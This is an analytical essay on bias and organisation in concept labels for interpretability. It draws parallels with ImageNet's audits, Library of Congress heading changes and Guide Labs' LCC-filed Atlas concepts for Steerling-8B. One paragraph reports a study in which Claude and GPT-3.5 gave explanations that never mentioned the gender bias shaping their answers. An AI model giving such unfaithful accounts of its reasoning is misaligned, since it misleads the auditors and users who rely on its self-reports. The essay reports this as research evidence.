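The best-documented case of inherited bias in machine learning is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that researchers used to train many vision systems. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy. When they built ImageNet in 2009, they removed the categories that WordNet marked as offensive, but many other offensive ones remained. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen report that ImageNet classed a picture of a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic".

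Yang, Qinami and colleagues audited all 2,832 categories for people in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). Twelve graduate students from four countries flagged categories that were offensive or, like "orphan", might cause offence when applied to a photograph. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers recommended against using any that scored below 4.

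| Stage | Categories removed | Categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | – | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After the check for offence | 1,593 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After the check for visibility | 1,081 | 158 | 133,697 |

Only about 6% of the categories survived. The second check mattered because people had found pictures even for categories that aren't visible. A photograph can't usually show that someone is Bahamian, but a search engine will return people in traditional Bahamian costume. Automated labelling has much the same weakness when it relies on the passages that activate a feature most strongly, since the most distinctive examples may also be the most stereotyped. A feature for a country might activate weakly on text about its tax policy and strongly on text about its folk dancing, and get a label about folk dancing.

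The audit also shows that a classifier can score well on a badly formed category. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories, and it reached 89% accuracy on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. The category was easy to recognize because many of its pictures showed ancient objects instead of people.

The cleanup of ImageNet also had faults. Workers gave "daughter" 5, the highest score, for visibility, although no photograph can establish whose daughter someone is. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that "rapper" contained only Black men in the cleaned version, and that 25,593 images from deleted categories remained under other labels. Feature catalogues could have this last problem too, because deleting a label does not change the feature or its effect on the model.

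ImageNet inherited biases from WordNet because its builders used WordNet's categories. A concept list arranged by a library scheme could inherit that scheme's biases in the same way. Atlas, for example, arranges its concept list by a Library of Congress scheme.

### Whose prejudice is it?

A feature label should describe what the model represents, including any prejudice. If a feature fires on mentions of immigrants and on descriptions of crime, and rarely on anything else, labelling it "immigration" would hide evidence an auditor needs. But if it fires only on immigration and the labelling model adds "crime", the label would describe a prejudice the feature doesn't have.

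In the 1970s, some of Berman's reviewers made a similar argument, saying that biased headings merely reflected the biased books in the collection. This is a weak defence of the headings, because a catalogue can describe a prejudiced book without adopting its language. Berman's remedy for "Yellow peril" was to place such works under relations between East and West and also under "Racism". Similarly, a feature label such as "links immigrants with crime" describes the association without endorsing it.

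Correcting a label's wording is easier than finding out whether the association it describes is really in the model. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that an explaining model can substitute its own learned associations for what a representation contains. Patchscopes takes an internal representation from one prompt, inserts it into another, and has the model describe it. In one example, the first prompt describes purple broccoli, but the model still describes the broccoli as green.

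Four models answered questions that offered two choices, the expected answer and the one given in the first prompt. Random guessing would be right half the time. On questions about gender, Llama 3 8B chose the answer from the prompt in 0% of cases and Qwen3 4B in 35%. On questions about culture, such as the country or religion associated with a person's name, the figures were 10% and 46%. But both models scored above 50% on age.

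Gong and colleagues also propose a correction. They ask the same question without the inserted representation to measure the model's expectation, and then subtract some of it. If $l$ is an answer's score with the representation, $l^*$ is its score without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, the new score is

$$(1+\alpha)\,l - \alpha\, l^*$$

Suppose "green" scores 3 with the representation and 4 without it, while "purple" scores 2 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 1, green gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and purple gets 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the answer changes from green to purple. On gender, the more stable version of this correction raised Llama 3 8B from 0% to 54% and Qwen3 4B from 35% to 76%.

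This test doesn't show whether the corrected method still reports a stereotype when the representation contains one, which an auditor needs to know. The first prompt always gave the unexpected answer, so a method that simply avoided stereotypes would have scored 100%. Adding an equal number of prompts with ordinary green broccoli would test this. Patchscopes also differs from the usual labelling routine, in which a model reads example passages, so the size of the effect may be different there.

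Asking the labelling model whether bias affected its labels won't help much. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested whether models' explanations of their answers mention the factors that influenced them. On one question about social bias, gender influenced the answers of both Claude and GPT-3.5, in opposite directions, but neither model's explanations ever mentioned it.

A better test would change one characteristic of the passages that activate a feature, such as the dialect or the gender of the person described. Researchers could then measure the feature's activity on the changed passages and have the labelling model write a new label.

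| | The label stays the same | The label changes |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's activity stays the same | No sign of bias on this characteristic | The difference probably comes from the labelling model |
| The feature's activity changes | The label may be missing a distinction the model makes | The label may be reporting a real distinction |

The swap must not change the meaning of the text, which is difficult with dialect because switching dialects changes many tokens at once. A control would help. For example, if replacing a man's name with another man's name changes a feature's activity as much as replacing it with a woman's name, the feature probably responds to particular names rather than gender.

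Switching off a feature linked to a prejudice doesn't always reduce the prejudice. When Tumurchuluun and colleagues switched off features linked to disability in Llama-Scope, the model's output moved towards the stereotype on average. In Gemma-Scope, a set of dictionaries for another model, it moved away. A user who switched off a feature labelled "disability stereotypes" to reduce bias might therefore increase it. The effect facet should record which way the output moved.

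### Revision with a public record

Libraries usually fix a bad heading by changing it and recording the change. For example, the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* changes "Ontario, Lake" to "America, Lake". It adds a note with the date, leaves the record's identification number unchanged, and keeps the former heading as a cross-reference so that readers who look for Lake Ontario will still find the books.

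The public record is a good model because it lets people see what changed and when, but it can't protect a vocabulary from whoever controls it. Fox (2026), in *Library of Congress*, reports that the Library made the change after President Trump ordered federal agencies to rename the lake. The proposal was approved in eight days with no public comment, whereas "Illegal aliens" stayed in use for seven years after the students first objected to it. The Library had earlier justified similar changes by saying that it follows the federal board on geographic names, but Fox points out that it uses "Great Britain" where the board prefers "United Kingdom".

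Catalogers who replace a biased heading must also decide how much of the old wording to keep. *Contra Berman* (Durusau, 2010) reports that Berman wanted "Yellow peril" removed even as a cross-reference. Removing it spares readers the phrase, but it also takes away one way for historians studying the phrase to find relevant works. For features, the old label could stay in the change history, where an auditor can find it, without appearing in ordinary search results.

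A larger problem is that people go on using old versions. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 vision models trained on large versions of ImageNet. Only one used the cleaned 2021 version, although 20 of the models had appeared since its release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's site no longer offered, and most of the rest used unofficial copies, many of them made from the 2011 version. Feature labels will probably have the same problem once people have downloaded them. Each set of labels should have a version number that studies can cite, and the publisher should clearly mark withdrawn versions.

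### Local vocabularies

Libraries can also change headings without waiting for the central list. Vassar College adopted alternatives to "Illegal aliens" in April 2021, seven months before the national change (Scalessa, *Library of Congress Subject Heading Change Announcement*, 2021). In September 2026, Library and Archives Canada created its own heading for Lake Ontario and told its staff to stop using the American one (Librarianship.ca, *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)"*, 2026). An earlier project in Saskatchewan worked with Indigenous peoples to establish headings that used their preferred terms.

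Libraries then have the extra work of maintaining the local list, and a search across several catalogues will miss books unless the system links the different headings for the same lake. Features are easier to handle because several sets of labels can share one set of feature numbers. A Turkish speaker and an English speaker could each describe feature 12,314, and both would know they meant the same feature. Users would still have to decide which set of labels to trust, and a search page would have to show one set first.

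Local labels would help most with offensive terms and unstated defaults, because those are largely problems of description, but they can't create a feature the SAE never learned. Barité describes a bolder proposal by Olson and Ward, who would expand a classification scheme to include concepts that oppose the dominant culture's view, even when little has been written about them. This is close to cultural warrant. A catalogue organized by concept could do the same, for example by keeping a class for a minority religion that has no feature in the dictionary.

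### Neutrality and measurable error

Smiraglia argues in *Cultural Pervasiveness or Objective Violence?* that no classification scheme can be universal, because people build each one to meet the needs of a particular group. Users then come to treat its builders' choices as facts. He contrasts modern schemes that people assume are objective with the *Seven Epitomes*, a Chinese imperial catalogue from about 7 or 6 BCE, whose creator openly used its arrangement to promote his own scholarly views.

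I think no arrangement suits every purpose, but some complaints about labels are testable and not just differences of outlook. If a feature is labeled "criminal slang", for example, the label can be proved wrong by showing that the feature fires on passages without any crime in them. Researchers can also measure whether labels for features that respond to Turkish predict activity less accurately than labels for comparable English features. They could match the features by how often they fire and have native speakers check the test passages, so that the judge's weakness in Turkish doesn't distort the result.

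Other choices can't be tested this way. Yang and colleagues asked workers to label the apparent gender of people in ImageNet as male, female or unsure. "Unsure" covered both unclear pictures and people whose gender expression didn't fit the other two options. Even if every worker had chosen "unsure" for a picture, no one could have told from the label which of these cases applied.

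## A concept library arranged by the Library of Congress Classification

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has made the most direct use of a library scheme found so far. It used a system called Atlas to compile a list of more than 33,000 concepts from samples of training text, filed the concepts under the Library of Congress Classification (LCC), and trained a model, Steerling-8B, to represent each one separately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) describes both Atlas and Steerling-8B. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

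### From documents to concepts

Atlas starts with roughly equal numbers of five kinds of documents: web pages, academic and reference works, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A program cuts them at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, then writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk.

The tags go into fields that depend on the kind of text. Web pages have fields for main topic, purpose, tone and minor topics. For example, a passage on how a Pokémon game generates rare creatures got "video-games" as a main topic, "how-to" as a purpose, "neutral" as a tone and "random-generation" as a minor topic. The fields for mathematics include proof technique, and those for code include programming language.

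| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | A program divides 6.6 million documents | 44 million chunks |
| Tagging | Mistral writes tags for each chunk | About 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct |
| Clustering | A program groups distinct tags that are close in meaning | 80,000 clusters |
| Filtering | Mistral scores each cluster's coherence, and the weakest go | About 63,000 clusters |
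| Merging | A program finds near-duplicates, and a language model relabels each merged group | Over 33,000 concepts |

Each concept has a label of a few words and a one-sentence description. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) gives the example of a passage about a Sumerian goddess choosing between two suitors. The tag "mesopotamian-mythology" leads to the concept "Ancient Mesopotamian studies", and "character-conflicts" leads to "Interpersonal disputes".

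Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and used it to label the whole corpus of 11 billion chunks. Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels, which were the weakest of the three sets that Mistral rated on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's labels on new chunks 2.94. A score of 2 counted as a success, although Mistral's instructions define it as a "minimal connection or only surface-level mention". People who rated small matched samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

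### Names before features

In Steerling-8B, unlike in an SAE, the names come before the features. A concept module sits between the body of the network and its output, and it rebuilds the internal state as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum of the directions of the known concepts (those on the Atlas list), each weighted by its activity. The second term is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 further directions that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder.

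The annotator labels chunks, not tokens, so training can't tell the model exactly where in a chunk a concept belongs. It asks only that the concept show up somewhere. If $k_{c,t}$ is the probability the model gives to concept $c$ at token $t$, the probability for the chunk is

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

For three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training raises this number if the annotator assigned the concept to the chunk and lowers it if not. The product covers only tokens hidden from the model, because Steerling-8B learns by filling in gaps instead of always predicting the next token.

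Guide Labs reports that the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the strength of the model's predictions. That figure includes both the known concepts and the 100,000 others, so we can't tell from it how much of a prediction passes through concepts that were named beforehand. The others have to be named afterwards, as SAE features do. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the output tokens they promote most. One responds to British spelling, another to "you" in six languages, and another to broken Unicode characters. These 100,000 concepts are somewhat less coherent than the known ones, but they include distinctions that a list of subjects would probably have missed.

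Naming a concept in advance doesn't guarantee that adjusting it will steer the model as intended. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Steerling-8B to spot medical emergencies in patient messages. In physician-written cases, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between caught and missed hazards, then set those concepts to various levels. Switching them off worked best, correcting 17 misses but spoiling 25 correct answers. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 correct answers, and the difference between the chosen and random concepts was not statistically significant.

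This result is discouraging but limited. Basu and colleagues chose concepts by activity rather than by name, and wrongly describe all 33,732 as medical. They ran the test soon after the model's release, which Guide Labs' *Our Blog* dates to 23 February 2026. They also set activity directly inside the module, whereas the August paper describes steering by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers. That paper reports that roughly a third of concepts at first never became active at any strength. After extra training on this kind of steering, along with other changes, a language model rated how clearly the intended concept appeared at an average of 1.25 out of 2, up from 1.07.

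### Filing the concepts

Guide Labs used a machine-readable outline of the LCC with 6,517 classes, arranged up to nine levels deep. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of these classes. Science has 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences have 15% each, and medicine has 8%. The paper doesn't explain how Guide Labs chose a class for each concept.

The paper states that the distribution "mirrors the composition of the pretraining corpus rather than a curatorial choice", but its own figures don't support this. Web pages and machine-written versions of them make up about 93% of the documents in the main training corpus and 84% of its tokens, but only about a fifth of the sample that produced the concepts. Balancing the sample was a curatorial choice, and a sensible one if the aim was to cover specialist subjects.

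The clustering step made the library's mix of subjects even less like the corpus's. It used each distinct tag once, so a tag that appeared a million times counted the same as one that appeared once. A field with a large technical vocabulary will therefore tend to get more concepts than a field people often write about in ordinary words. Analysis, geometry and algebra together have over 3,700 concepts, about 11% of the library, while the two dedicated mathematics collections supply about 2% of the training tokens. Other sources also contain some mathematics, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

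The total is also slightly uncertain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says the merging step produced 33,732 concepts. Elsewhere it gives the same number for the annotator's full vocabulary, which consists of approximately 33,606 subject concepts, 80 tone labels, 38 labels for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment. These can't both be right. The 126 additional labels are too few to affect the percentages, but it is unclear whether the tone labels, which belong to no discipline, also have a place in the LCC.

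### Whether people recognize the concepts

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Guide Labs ran a study with human annotators. For each concept they saw only a list of words that are unusually common in its chunks, ranked by

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "cholera" is one word in 500 in a concept's chunks and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 200.

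In the first phase, nine people named 100 concepts and rated how clearly each list pointed to a single idea. Their ratings averaged 3.52 out of 5. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
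| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A different concept from nearby in the LCC | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that Atlas can name concepts well, but 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the library. The original sample took ten concepts from each of the nine largest branches and ten from all the others, so science supplied 10% of the sample instead of 38%. The comparison with people was also uneven, because they had only the word list, while Mistral had written its labels from 50 to 100 tags. A label can also fit a list of words perfectly even if the annotator keeps assigning it to the wrong passages. The paper acknowledges that the study tests the labelling method, not each concept.

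### How the design measures up

Atlas relies mainly on literary warrant, since it includes a concept because tags from real text support it. The filter resembles Hulme's neglected second condition, that a heading must accurately describe what its books share. Atlas also links each concept to its tags, so someone could check years later why it was included. Guide Labs wrote the lists for tone, demographic groups and alignment to suit its own needs, so they have a different warrant. Recording which warrant applies to each label would help.

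The tag fields are a good start on facets, but the published method groups tags by meaning without using the fields. The result is largely a single list of subjects, with tone added back as a separate vocabulary. Guide Labs' second library, built from educational web pages and described in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026), is better faceted. It separates content, tone, document type and named entities, so a passage can be about GPS, instructional in tone and part of a tutorial. Content is still partly enumerative, because the library lists "19th century", "19th and 20th century history" and "19th and 20th century literature" as separate concepts when combining facets for period and subject could express all three.

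The arrangement is a weaker hierarchy than it looks, because its links run between LCC classes, not between concepts. Each occupied node holds an average of 13 concepts, with nothing to show which are broader or how they are related. Merging clusters that differed "only in granularity or phrasing" probably also removed some useful links. A thesaurus would merge concepts that differ only in phrasing, but would keep a broad concept and a narrow one separate and link them. The low score for names from nearby in the LCC suggests that closeness in the scheme is a poor guide to closeness in meaning, though the score may partly depend on how Guide Labs picked the names.

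Guide Labs chose the level of detail by trying up to 100,000 clusters and stopping where coherence no longer improved much. This is a reasonable engineering rule, but coherence doesn't measure whether the clusters match what people need to find. In the second library, exhaustivity is a problem because each chunk gets an average of 14.73 labels. Monson reports that "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58% of chunks, so limiting a search to that label would exclude only about a sixth of them.

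Naming is one of the better parts. The descriptions can serve as scope notes, and the 14 million tags would make excellent cross-references, taking a reader from "missing dog" to the right concept. But labels and descriptions don't always agree. Monson and colleagues show a concept labelled "Planetary moons" whose description covers only icy moons, which would exclude Earth's. The second library also has two concepts called "Academic writing", one for the process of composing texts and one for the formal style, with no qualifier to tell them apart.

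The risk of bias is greater here than with SAE features, because a bad label can affect the model as well as the catalogue. If the annotator assigned "criminal slang" to harmless passages in African American English, Steerling-8B would learn to represent them that way, and a test against the annotator's labels would count this as correct. Mistral wrote the tags, scored the clusters, named them and judged the assignments, so its biases could pass every automated check. The LCC adds an older imbalance, because it has two top-level classes for the history of the Americas, E and F, and only one for the history of the rest of the world. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which sorted Harvard Library volumes by the LCC's main classes, treated E and F as one because they have the same name. Atlas also has 20 main branches instead of 21, probably for the same reason.

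### A concept that several disciplines share

The LCC divides knowledge by discipline, as Dewey's scheme does. The effect is easier to see in the second library, whose dataset card, *FineWeb Atlas (v0)*, lists one field for each concept's primary LCC path. "Abortion" is under political science and "Abortion legislation" is under law. Two concepts are called "Abortion debate", one under political science and the other in the class for philosophy, psychology and religion. None of the four is under medicine, so a person who browsed only the medical concepts would miss them all. An auditor who switched off everything under law would remove only one.

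A concept shared by several disciplines can also end up under only one of them. "A/B testing", a statistical method for comparing two versions of something, is under the social sciences. Someone who looked for it under mathematics wouldn't find it, although it would fit there just as well. The figure of 38% for science in the first library therefore depends partly on where Guide Labs put concepts that could have gone elsewhere.

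Each concept could instead have several classes, chosen using the second library's counts of how often each pair of concepts occurs in the same chunk. If "Abortion legislation" often appears in the same chunks as medical concepts, it should have a second place under medicine. Without a cut-off, common concepts would end up in every class. One option, adapted from the Library of Congress's one-fifth rule for assigning headings, would be to add a class if at least a fifth of a concept's chunks also contain a subject concept from that class. This rule depends on the existing classes being mostly right, so a person should check a sample of the suggested classes.

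### What the mapping was for

Guide Labs used the LCC to show how the concepts are distributed, to draw a balanced sample for the human study, and to find plausible wrong names for the second phase. In the second library, taxonomy groups also determine the colours on a map of the concepts. These are useful jobs, but none of them affects what the model learns. The loss for the known concepts treats them as a flat list. If $p_c$ is the model's probability that concept $c$ appears in a chunk, the loss for that concept is

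$$-\log p_c \ \text{ if the annotator assigned it, and } \ -\log(1-p_c) \ \text{ if not}$$

The training loss is an average over all $n$ known concepts. Suppose a chunk is about algebra and the model wrongly gives a probability of 0.5 to another concept. That adds $0.69/n$ to the loss whether the other concept is geometry or lyric poetry, although a librarian would consider geometry a much smaller mistake.

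Steerling-8B is therefore not evidence that a library hierarchy improves a model, or that a model trained on concepts will organize them by discipline. Testing whether a hierarchy improves a model would require a second model with a loss that penalizes near misses less. The poor fit of neighbouring LCC names suggests that the LCC may not be the best hierarchy for that test.

Keeping the scheme out of training does let anyone replace it without retraining the model. Researchers could file the same concepts once by discipline and once in a scheme like Gnoli's, where each concept has a constant code that combines with others. They could then give auditors a list of subjects, including some that cross disciplines, and compare how many relevant concepts the auditors find with each scheme and how long they take.
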